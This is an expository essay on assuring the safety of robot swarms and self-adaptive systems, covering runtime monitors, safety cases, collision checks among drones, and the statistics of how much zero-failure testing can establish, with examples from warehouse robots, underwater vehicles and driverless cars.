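Edmonds's second task involved a similar risk. The agents had to pile up tokens to defend against simulated avalanches, whose pattern could differ at each trial. A system could win one generation by exploiting a particular pattern, but it needed a more general strategy to succeed in the long term.

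### Steering simulations towards steady states

Even a large set of ordinary simulations may leave out the starting conditions that cause problems for a swarm. De Wolf, Holvoet and Samaey (2006), in *Development of Self-organising Emergent Applications with Simulation-Based Numerical Analysis*, use a numerical algorithm to steer the simulations towards the information designers need. Their industrial example is again a system of AGVs, for which they say designers need guarantees about overall behaviour before anyone considers self-organisation.

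The technique is one of the "equation-free" methods, which are used for systems where the rules for individuals are known but no equation describes the whole. According to Marschler, these methods switch between a detailed simulation and a coarse description, using short bursts of simulation to supply the missing information.

In the warehouse, the coarse description could be just x, the number of robots standing still outside the delivery site. The algorithm takes a value of x, sets up many detailed arrangements with that many stationary robots, and simulates each for one minute. It then averages the number of stationary robots at the end to get F(x). In a steady state, F(x) = x, so the number does not change on average. The state is stable if the slope of F at that point is between −1 and 1, because small disturbances then shrink.

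Suppose that F(1) = 1.5 and F(5) = 3.5. The line through these points has a slope of 0.5 and reaches F(x) = x at x = 2, so the algorithm tries two stationary robots next. If the average after a minute is still two, it has found a steady state. If further runs nearby also confirm the slope, a small disturbance halves every minute.

Suppose further runs give F(7) = 6 and F(9) = 10. The line through these points has a slope of 2 and reaches F(x) = x at x = 8. This steady state is unstable, because once nine robots have stopped, the jam tends to grow. Ordinary simulations that start with every robot moving would settle at around two stationary robots and might never reveal the tipping point at eight.

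Designers can repeat the analysis for larger swarms to find the size at which the stable state disappears. *An equation-free approach to agent-based computation* applies this kind of analysis to a model of investors who imitate each other. Short simulation runs showed that the stable state disappears once imitation becomes strong enough. At that turning point, the stable state merges with an unstable one and both vanish. In the warehouse, extra robots might bring the steady states at two and eight closer together until they merge, after which even a freely moving swarm would jam. Designers who simply extended the collision trend from 20 robots to 30 would miss such a change.

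De Wolf, Holvoet and Samaey write that their analysis yields "macroscopic guarantees". They consider it feasible where formal proof is not, and more reliable than merely observing simulations. But such a guarantee is an empirical finding about the average behaviour of a simulated system. In the example, an average of two stationary robots out of 20 just meets the 10 per cent limit, but the swarm exceeds that limit whenever three are stationary at once.

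The finding also assumes that x is enough to predict what happens next, but two robots stuck at the entrance to the delivery area cause more trouble than two stuck in a corner. A collision that happens once in a thousand runs would barely affect the average, so the method is much better suited to assessing the risk of jams than of rare collisions.

### When people adapt to the system

Edmonds and Bryson do not claim certainty for any of these results. They would trust only hypotheses that have survived many attempts to refute them, and even those may fail a later test. Developers can rely on a surviving hypothesis only within the range that testers covered. Edmonds accordingly promises "fallible but high levels of reliability" in a chapter of Brueckner and colleagues' volume.

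Analysing a system apart from its use also falls short because people adapt to a new system, as criminals do in Edmonds and Bryson's fraud-detection example. The system must also work with other systems, which different programmers wrote for different and sometimes unknown purposes. Edmonds and Bryson direct this argument at formal design, but it applies to laboratory trials too.

Suppose the warehouse staff can mark items as urgent, and in the trials they mark one in twenty. After release they notice that urgent goods arrive sooner and start marking almost everything. The robots then operate mostly in conditions that the trials barely covered. Repeating the trials would not have revealed this, because the staff formed the habit only by working with the system.

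Edmonds, one of the main advocates of experiment, later argued in *System Farming* (2008) that statistical methods have limitations similar to those of formal design when systems are complex. He came to regard work before release as only part of what such systems need, and called for a shift from one-off design beforehand to continual management afterwards, to prevent disasters rather than optimise performance.

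### Induction from past trials

Experiment cannot guarantee safety if a guarantee has to rule out failure, because a swarm that has survived any number of trials may still have a collision in the next run. Edmonds and Bryson reply that natural science also relies on experiment and has produced knowledge good enough to build spacecraft, and they see no reason why software could not become similarly reliable.

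Every empirical engineering discipline depends on past trials. Builders trust a steel girder because earlier girders made by the same process have held, and Edmonds points out that they still test it for flaws. A proof about the swarm relies on induction too, because engineers can know the robots' braking distance only from past measurements.

This is a good reply to general doubts about induction, but it is less convincing for systems that adapt. It is reasonable to infer from past trials when the system and its surroundings stay the same in the respects that matter. Builders have good grounds to expect this of steel, and spacecraft designers can use mechanics to work out which differences matter. The designers of a warehouse swarm with fixed, well-understood rules can make a similar case if the warehouse and its staff change little. Their case is much weaker if the rules came from an evolutionary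 search that nobody can explain, or if the robots keep changing the rules after release.

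## The view that assurance must continue while the system runs

Warehouse robots that keep adjusting the distance at which they give way will be following untested rules a month after release. Supporters of runtime assurance conclude that engineers must keep collecting evidence while the robots are running. In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019), Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues call for "perpetual assurances", a process in which people and the system itself keep producing evidence that the system meets its requirements.

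### Uncertainty that only operation can resolve

The case for continuing assurance while the system runs starts from the uncertainties that remain at release. As the robots change their rules, the model that engineers verified stops matching them. The owner or a new regulation may change the system's goals, and the robots' only information about their surroundings comes from noisy sensors. People may also ignore the operating instructions or replace a component without telling anyone. Further study before release would reduce some of this uncertainty, but nobody can measure beforehand how many items the staff will mark as urgent next spring, because the staff have not formed the habit yet.

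Weyns and colleagues would still use conventional methods before release for every part of the system that these uncertainties hardly affect. For the rest, the system has to monitor the source of uncertainty, use the observations to reduce that uncertainty, and add the resulting evidence to the safety case. For example, a warehouse robot could record how far it rolls each time it brakes to keep its estimate of the floor's grip up to date.

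People and the system share the work of assurance. People do the formal proofs and simulation studies, because these take mathematical skill and detailed knowledge of the design. The system can run simpler checks itself, such as comparing a record of its recent behaviour with a stated rule or confirming that an invariant holds at a given step. Engineers can do model checking and testing before release, and the software can repeat these checks on updated models. Experts may still have to supply some of the new evidence, and all of it must be readable by the people who approve the system, audit it or investigate its failures.

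The new evidence must also arrive before the system does anything that the previous safety case did not cover. A robot that has learned a shorter give-way distance must therefore wait for the check before using it. Engineers can shorten the wait by doing the slow part, deriving a formula, before release. The system then only has to replace the unknown quantities in the formula with measured values. For example, if measurements show that a wet floor has halved the robot's braking rate, the formula for stopping distance gives 1 m at top speed instead of 0.5 m.

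### ENTRUST: a safety case completed in use

The ENTRUST method applies these ideas in seven stages, five before release and two that repeat during operation. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, demonstrated it on a simulated underwater vehicle that measures a property of the sea, such as salinity, while out of contact with its operators. A controller sets the vehicle's speed and chooses which of its three sensors to switch on. In every 10 m, the vehicle should take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. Among the settings that meet both requirements, the controller should choose the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy and travel time. If it finds no suitable setting within two seconds of a change in a sensor, the vehicle must stop.

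In the first stage, engineers model the controller and the vehicle separately. They leave blanks in the vehicle model for anything they cannot know yet, here the rate at which each sensor will deliver measurements. They then verify the controller model with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. The researchers checked the rule about stopping and nine general properties, including that the controller never gets stuck and that it carries out every plan it makes. Each general property took less than 12 minutes to check.

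The third stage produces an incomplete safety case, which contains the proof of the stopping rule but only placeholders for evidence on measurements, energy and cost. The engineers then assemble the controller and install it in the vehicle. An interpreter runs the verified controller models directly, so the engineers do not have to translate them into program code, which might introduce new errors.

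During operation, the controller updates the vehicle model with the observed sensor rates, then uses the probabilistic model checker PRISM to check 147 settings (seven sensor combinations at 21 speeds each). It adopts the most efficient setting that passes and fills in the blanks in the safety case with the results, so the safety case always contains the justification for the current setting.

In one scenario the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements a second. Sensor 3 then slowed to one a second, so the two sensors could take only 18 measurements per 10 m, of which the researchers calculated about 13 would be accurate. The controller switched from sensor 3 to sensor 1, which takes five measurements a second, and raised the speed to 3.2 m/s, giving about 28 measurements per 10 m. Checking all the settings took less than 1.5 seconds, within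 the two-second limit. Later in the simulation, sensors 2 and 3 both slowed down and the vehicle continued on sensor 1 alone at 2.1 m/s. A vehicle that kept its original settings would have obtained only seven accurate measurements per 10 m.

These results come from 2,100 seconds of simulated time, with faults that the researchers chose and that the model had parameters for. In this example the controller updates only the measurement rates, while the relation between speed and accuracy stays as the engineers wrote it. If a sensor kept measuring at the same rate but began to give wrong readings, the calculation would not change and the safety case would still show success. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the vehicle itself works correctly and that its requirements are right.

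The time needed to check a system grows exponentially with its size, and the researchers consider their tools suitable for up to hundreds of settings. Twenty warehouse robots that could each choose among five give-way distances would have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, joint settings.

### A monitor and a fallback

Runtime assurance in a narrower sense avoids this calculation. It lets the system choose freely but limits the harm a bad choice can do. A complex, unverified controller operates the machine, while a simple, verified monitor compares the machine's state with a limit. If the machine is about to cross the limit, the monitor switches control to an equally simple fallback, such as braking. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, after a design that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in 1996. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms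 in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) builds on a later version that puts the monitor on separate hardware, where a crash of the main operating system cannot disable it.

In the warehouse, the monitor would measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and apply the brakes if it fell to a set limit. A robot at 2 m/s needs up to 0.66 m to stop, but a limit of 0.66 m would be too short. A monitor that checks ten times a second may measure 0.67 m, leave the brakes off, and measure 0.47 m at the next check. The limit has to include the 0.2 m that the robot travels between checks, so it should be 0.86 m. The robot will then stop before reaching any stationary obstacle that it detects from more than 0.86 m away, provided the cameras and brakes work as assumed.

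As with Nafz and colleagues' result checker, the proof holds whatever the learning software does, so the robots can revise their rules every night.

### Certification at runtime

In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) uses the safety case to decide what a monitor should watch. He defines certification as a judgement that the risks of using a particular system in a particular setting are acceptable. Authorities have traditionally made this judgement about a finished product. If an adaptive system takes its final form only in use, he argues, part of the judgement has to be made during use too. Rushby would keep the work done before release. He thinks it has become so effective that accidents seldom happen under the conditions designers anticipated, and he expects most software failures to come from broken assumptions.

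He proposes writing a safety claim as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the description S of the system together prove the requirement R. Engineers can then identify which assumptions the system could check while it runs. For example, the warehouse robot is assumed to be able to brake at 4 m/s², and it can test this whenever it brakes. If the check fails, the proof no longer applies, even if no obstacle is near and no collision is imminent. The robot could then slow down until its stopping distance is short enough again.

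Some assumptions are hard to check in this way. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made several wild movements after the unit that measures its motion restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart program assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby thinks no monitor could feasibly have checked this assumption directly, because faulty components are often impossible to recognise. He suggests recording how software behaves during tests and raising an alarm if it behaves differently in use. The alarm may indicate a fault or only a situation the testers left out, so logging it may be wiser than intervening. For robots that learn, engineers would need to choose carefully what to record, since the robots' behaviour is supposed to change.

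Six months earlier, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London had stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and both had known faults. The aircraft used the one with the higher health rating, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. A monitor that checked the computers against their detailed requirements would not have detected the problem, because the requirements were wrong.

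Rushby concludes that monitors should watch properties closely related to the safety of the whole system. A monitor must also be able to detect, at a definite moment, that a property has been violated. It can do this for "the pumps run at least once an hour", but not for "the pumps will eventually move fuel", because however long the pumps have been idle, they might still start. In the warehouse, a monitor cannot enforce the rule that every robot eventually clears the aisle, but it can raise an alarm when a robot has stood there for two minutes.

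### Systems that join up in use

A complete safety case for one machine may not cover its later cooperation with machines from other makers. Conditional safety certificates are meant to fill this gap. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, explain how each maker certifies in advance what its machine can guarantee and what it requires of its partners and surroundings in return. When two machines meet, their software checks the requirements of each against the guarantees of the other, then monitors any conditions that may change. The analysis behind the certificates is still done offline, and only the matching and monitoring happen in use.

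Their example is a platoon of two trucks, in which the rear truck follows automatically at a short distance to save fuel. The distance is safe if the rear truck can stop behind the front one even when the front truck brakes as hard as it can:

d = v_F ρ + ½aρ² + (v_F + aρ)² / 2b_F − v_L² / 2b_L

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the following and leading trucks, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The follower may accelerate at rate a during that time and then brakes at a rate of at least b_F, while the leader brakes at a rate of at most b_L. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

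Suppose both trucks travel at 25 m/s, with a = 1 m/s², b_F = 5 m/s² and b_L = 6 m/s² (invented values). With good radio contact and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, they need 13 m between them. If rain disturbs the radio link and the reaction time rises to 0.5 seconds, they need 26 m. Designers who had to fix the distance before release would need to choose 26 m or more for every journey and give up part of the fuel saving. Certificates that take the current reaction time into account allow the shorter distance in good conditions. However, the trucks need a reliable way to detect when conditions have worsened, and engineers must verify this detection method beforehand.

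### Collision checks among eight drones

Field evidence for monitors in swarms is scarce. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on methods for swarms and found that only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent included an outdoor experiment with more than three drones. They then tested a collision monitor outdoors on eight small drones.

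Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its measured position and speed. It broadcasts the box by radio and compares it with the boxes it receives from others. If its box overlaps another, the drone brakes and hovers, with no central computer involved.

In 140 test flights, drones were following a target on the ground when a signal ordered all of them to the same point at the same altitude. The monitors detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and the drones avoided every one. This is direct evidence that such a monitor can work on cheap hardware, in wind and with imprecise satellite positions. But the trials involved only one kind of emergency and one response, and the average does not show how short the shortest warning was. The trials also tested the detection of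 real collisions more thoroughly than the avoidance of false alarms. A monitor that calculates its boxes too quickly makes them too large, and drones may then stop when there is no risk of collision.

The flights also exposed problems that had not appeared in simulation. The simulated radio network delivered every message without delay, whereas the real drones received only about 60 per cent of the messages they should have. Phillips and colleagues calculated a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent, that at least one of five successive messages would get through. This assumes that losses are independent, but interference may well block several messages in a row. Messages can also arrive too late. The fifth message leaves two seconds after the first, and the slowest message in the second series of flights took 2.8 seconds to arrive. A fifth message that slow would arrive 4.8 seconds after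 the danger first appeared in a four-second forecast.

The monitor's own program also needed repair. The researchers had given it 5 milliseconds to calculate a box, but in the first series it took up to 16 because it started another round of calculation whenever any time was left. After a correction, the longest calculation took 5.3 milliseconds.

### How much risk a monitor leaves

To claim a failure rate, engineers need to know the monitor's coverage, which is the share of dangerous faults that it detects and contains. Giacomossi and colleagues derive the coverage required for a proposed swarm of search-and-rescue drones. Unverified software divides the search area among the drones, and a separate monitor on each drone checks the motors, battery, satellite positioning and radio link. When the monitor finds a fault, it can limit the drone's speed, make it land or send it home, and the other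 drones take over its part of the search. The target is fewer than one uncontrolled crash per ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

In their model, a crash happens if the flight computer fails and the monitor misses the failure, or if the monitor's own hardware fails unnoticed. The crash rate is approximately

λ_crash ≈ λ_FC (1 − C) + λ_M

where λ_FC is the failure rate of the flight computer, C the coverage and λ_M the rate of undetected failures in the monitor. The researchers assume 10⁻⁴ per hour for the computer and 10⁻⁸ for the monitor. The monitor's own failures use up a tenth of the permitted risk, which leaves 9 × 10⁻⁸ for missed computer failures. Dividing this by 10⁻⁴ gives 0.0009, so the coverage must exceed 0.9991.

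| Coverage | Missed computer failures per hour | Undetected monitor failures per hour | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.999 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9991 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9999 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

A monitor that catches 99 per cent of failures misses the target by a factor of ten. The coverage required depends heavily on how often the computer fails. If it fails ten times as often, coverage has to exceed 0.99991, but if it fails only once in a million hours, just over 0.91 is enough. The target applies to one drone, so 20 drones that exactly meet it would together have 2 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour when all are flying.

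The calculation leaves out the chance of a second failure while a damaged drone is flying home, but this makes little difference. Giacomossi and colleagues put that chance at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a ten-minute flight, and a drone has to fly home only about once in 10,000 hours, so second failures add about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour. The paper describes 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ as below the threshold of 10⁻⁷, although it is 170 times as large, and the two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a probability per flight home and the second is a rate per hour.

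A more serious problem is that the researchers modelled the monitor as independent of the computers it watches, though they acknowledge that a shared power supply or clock could disable them together. If just one computer failure in 500 also disabled the monitor, coverage could not exceed 0.998, and the swarm would miss its target however good the monitor was otherwise.

The monitor must also be fast enough. After a motor fault, a drone with six rotors starts to roll and becomes uncontrollable at a tilt of about 30 degrees. The researchers give the time available as √(2Δφ/α), where Δφ is that angle in radians and α is the angular acceleration. They allow 50 milliseconds to detect the fault and another 50 to respond, and say typical drones have 80 to 150 milliseconds. Their example values give α = 120 rad/s² and a limit of 93 milliseconds, slightly less than the 100 they allow. They leave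 the exact limit to be confirmed on real hardware. The analysis is theoretical, nobody has yet built the monitor, and its failure rate of 10⁻⁸ is a design requirement.

### Hazards of the whole swarm

The figure of 0.9991 concerns the crash of a single drone. Giacomossi and colleagues set a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a collision between several drones, but they compare the remaining risk with 10⁻⁷ when they argue that the monitor limits the effects of the swarm software's errors. Under the same formula, a monitor with a coverage of 0.9991 meets the 10⁻⁷ figure if the software issues a dangerous flight path less than once in 9,000 hours. To meet the 10⁻⁹ target, the software would have to do so less than once in 900,000 hours, which is a demanding requirement for software that the design treats as untrusted. A further layer of collision avoidance would reduce the risk, but it also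 runs as untrusted software.

The monitor's rules also concern only the drone that carries it, and none of them sets a minimum distance to other drones. Reich and colleagues note that the distance between two trucks is a property of the platoon, not of either truck alone. The eight outdoor drones could monitor such a property because they exchanged their boxes. Comparing pairs does not detect every hazard, however. The warehouse swarm breaks its rule on standing robots when three of the 20 are stationary outside the delivery site, and a robot that sees one neighbour waiting cannot tell whether two more are waiting elsewhere. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which every robot's own monitor reported compliance while the group as a whole broke a rule.

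A monitor for the whole swarm has to combine reports from many robots, so it depends on the network. If four reports out of ten go missing, as they did among the eight drones, the monitor may count two stationary robots when there are three or four. It must either treat missing reports as a possible danger, which makes false alarms more common, or risk overlooking a jam.

A fallback can also create a hazard. Stopping is safe for a lone warehouse robot in an open space, and the underwater vehicle can wait at zero speed until its sensors recover. But a warehouse robot that stops in an aisle forces the robots behind it to stop too. Each monitor correctly prevents a collision, but together they cause the jam that the safety requirements forbid. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit is dangerous because it blocks the way out. Drones cannot stop their motors in the air, and eight drones hovering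 near each other still need a safe way to separate before their batteries run out. Giacomossi and colleagues assign each drone a fixed altitude in advance for the return flight. Swarm designers therefore need a fallback for the whole group, and they have to examine before release what happens when many robots use it at once.

### Verifying the monitor

Defenders of offline evidence can object that runtime assurance only shifts the problem to the monitor, which someone must verify before release. Weyns and colleagues accept this and require evidence for every component and human activity that provides assurance while the system runs. For example, a model checker used during operation must be certified for that purpose. The evidence for ENTRUST comes partly from testing, which supports the interpreter that runs the controller models. The case for UPPAAL and PRISM rests on testing and their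 long record of successful use.

Supporters of runtime assurance reply that a simple monitor is much easier to verify than the system it watches. The warehouse monitor compares one distance with one limit, so engineers can prove it correct for every possible measurement. The learning software is harder to check because it may contain thousands of numbers set by training. The monitor also stays the same while the robots adapt, so evidence about its program remains valid.

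This reply is convincing for hazards that a simple measurement reveals, such as a short distance or a low battery. It is weaker when the hazard is hard to recognise. If robots may pass close to boxes but must keep well away from people, the monitor may need a learned vision program to tell the two apart. The monitor's logic can still be simple and proven, but its coverage then depends on how often the vision program mistakes a person for a box. Engineers can avoid the problem by having the monitor treat every object as a person, but the warehouse then runs more slowly.

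Engineers also have to show that a monitor reaches the coverage it needs. Giacomossi and colleagues propose deliberately introducing faults and counting how many the monitor catches, but they leave the trials to future work. To claim a coverage of at least 0.9991 with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 3,300 independent trials without a miss, because a monitor with exactly that coverage would have a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. By the same calculation, 140 forced collisions without a miss support a coverage of only about 0.98, and only for the kinds of collision the testers arranged.

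## How much a finite number of tests can show

The figure of 3,300 trials for a monitor comes from a formula that applies to any series of tests without a failure, including tests of robots or cars. The formula measures the gap left by running too few tests. To isolate that gap from the others, we assume for now that the simulator reproduces the warehouse perfectly and that the robots' rules never change.

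### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a run contains a harmful collision. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A swarm that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so such a series is weak evidence of a lower rate. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the rate at which the clean series would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

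(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The engineer rejects any higher failure rate because it would make a series of tests without failures even less likely.

The table applies the formula to warehouse runs of 500 seconds. Its last row shows the target Giacomossi and colleagues set for collisions between several drones.

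| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Clean runs | Time with real robots | Time in a simulator 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 runs | 299 | 42 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| Below 1 in 1,000 runs | 2,995 | 17 days | 25 minutes |
| Below 1 in 10,000 runs | 29,956 | 173 days | 4 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 runs | about 3 million | 47 years | 17 days |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | about 22 billion (3 billion hours) | 342,000 years | 342 years |

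If some runs fail, the limit rises. The 3 in 3/n becomes about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 9.2 after four. Four harmful runs in 2,000, as in the earlier example, therefore give a limit of about 0.0046. That is about 0.0026 above the observed rate of 0.002, so the example's allowance of 0.002 for the limited number of tests was slightly too small.

A swarm also has to be much safer than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. A swarm whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through all the runs without a failure, and one at a tenth of the limit has a 74 per cent chance.

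The test runs must be independent and resemble the conditions the swarm will face in use. If designers run 3,000 tests in only ten warehouse layouts, and the danger depends mainly on the layout, they learn little more than they would from ten tests.

### Ultra-high reliability

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined what such limits mean for software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. They call a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. Their main example permits a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

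Repairing the software during the tests does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the probability kept falling at the same rate, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd bug, because the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause a failure.

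Redundancy can reduce the testing needed only if the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two or more fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs, they found far more simultaneous errors than independent versions would have made. Without independence, testers have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing any other ultra-reliable system. Twenty warehouse robots with identical software are even less likely to fail independently, because every robot has the same bugs.

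Butler and Finelli found one exception, in systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected test time for their target falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 1.3 years at one input a day. A fast simulator can also shorten the testing of a swarm. A thousand computers, each simulating the warehouse 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. With a perfect simulator and enough computers, testers could therefore check even for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but an error in a real simulator could easily hide a much larger failure rate.

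Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much test results should change an assessor's existing beliefs. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, recalls their example of commercial aircraft, in which the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to any confidence an assessor already had that the accident rate was below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

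### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

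That is the most favourable case because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate a rate to within 20 per cent, and the distance needed to show a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers. For the improvement, shown in the last row, they required an 80 per cent chance of detecting it if it is real.

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
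|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20 per cent improvement | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

By 2015 Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, with 11 crashes and no deaths. From this record, the zero-failure formula can establish only an upper bound of 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate.

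Fleets can grow far beyond 100 cars. In the mailing-list exchange of December 2025, Derek Jones objected that 100,000 cars, each driving one hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how a developer can justify mass operation before it begins. Whether a fleet already on the road has proved safe is a separate question, and the public bears the risk before anyone can answer it.

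Even for a large fleet, how much testing can show depends on the type of harm. Driving 100 million miles without a death would support a claim that the fleet's death rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, but that limit is still nearly three times the human rate. If the fleet's injury rate were similar to that of human drivers, slightly more driving would be enough to estimate it to within 20 per cent.

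All these figures hold only if the car and its surroundings stay the same, and Strigini agrees with critics that they normally don't. He still defends the calculation, because a claim without enough evidence under ideal conditions can hardly have enough under real ones.

### Bar-Yam's counting argument

A failure rate is a single number, but designers often want to know how a system will behave in each situation. Bar-Yam (2013), in *The Limits of Phenomenology*, proves that a complete description of this kind grows exponentially if it comes from observation alone. If specifying the conditions takes I_C bits and specifying the response takes I_A bits, the description takes

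I_S = I_A × 2^(I_C) bits

because it has to list a response for every combination of conditions. In Pavlov's experiments on dogs there were three yes-or-no conditions: whether a bell had previously accompanied food, whether it was ringing now, and whether food was present. They give eight combinations, which is manageable. With 200 such conditions there are about 10⁶⁰.

The warehouse swarm has far too many possible arrangements to test them all. If the 10 m by 10 m floor is divided into 400 squares, each half a metre wide, 20 interchangeable robots can occupy different squares in about 2.8 × 10³³ ways. Adding one more robot multiplies that number by about 18. At a billion tests a second, testing each arrangement of the 20 robots once would take almost 10¹⁷ years. This count leaves out the robots' speeds, their loads and anything they have learned.

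The zero-failure bound avoids this difficulty because it depends on the number of runs, not the number of possible arrangements. Thirty thousand runs without a failure, chosen at random in the proportions that occur in use, support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But if all arrangements were equally likely, that rate would still allow about 10²⁹ dangerous ones, and the designers would not know which. If a manager then moves a shelf and robots begin to gather in one of the dangerous arrangements, the failure rate can rise far above the bound.

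Chip makers also faced too many input combinations to test. A Pentium socket of the 1990s had 273 pins, and Intel processors of that decade reached customers with errors despite extensive testing. Bar-Yam says manufacturers responded by building chips from modules with fewer inputs and testing each module and its connections. Ten modules with 20 yes-or-no inputs each have about 10 million input combinations in total, compared with about 10⁶⁰ for a single block with 200 inputs. Designers cannot divide a swarm so neatly, because it takes several robots to form a jam.

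Bar-Yam's theorem allows for any response to any condition, but a real system's responses to different conditions are related. Engineers can model those relations to predict what the system will do in untested situations. For example, those who assume that 18 robots will behave much like 15 or 20 are using a simple model in which intermediate conditions produce intermediate results. Bar-Yam concludes that models are indispensable for complex systems but cannot provide certainty, since tests can check only a tiny share of their predictions.

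### Adding prior knowledge

Designers know more about the warehouse swarm than its test results show. They may have proved that no permitted give-way distance leads to a head-on collision, or they may have used similar robots for years. Strigini thinks it is more realistic to ask how much testing adds to this knowledge than to treat the tests as the only evidence.

Bayesian inference assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the tests and revises those probabilities afterwards. The result can depend heavily on initial probabilities that the assessor chose for convenience. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference, which is meant to reduce this risk. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable initial probabilities consistent with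 those beliefs.

In a simple version, an assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε and has no view on how the remaining probability is distributed. The claim to support is that the rate is at most b, a limit higher than ε. In the worst case, a good swarm has a rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate only just above b, which makes the two hard to tell apart. After n clean runs, confidence in the claim is then at least

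θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If b is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000, an assessor who starts with θ = 0.9 reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 8,300 clean runs, instead of the 30,000 that the zero-failure bound requires. The assessor needs about 32,700 runs if θ = 0.5 and about 57,100 if θ = 0.1.

Prior knowledge helps much less when the required reliability is ultra-high. If b is 10⁻⁹ per hour, ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and θ is 0.9, the assessor still needs about 830 million failure-free hours. After 10,000 such hours, confidence has risen only from 0.9 to 0.9000008. This agrees with what Littlewood and Strigini found for aircraft.

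The method assumes the assessor has good grounds for θ, which must come from proofs, the quality of the design work or experience with similar systems. It also needs a model of how the test results depend on each other. The simple version treats the results as independent, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) disputes that Bayesian assessors need this assumption.

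### Looking for rare failures

In most runs of ordinary random testing, nothing dangerous happens. In a simulator, designers can make dangerous situations more frequent and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, published in 2026, cites earlier research that applied this technique to automated vehicles changing lanes.

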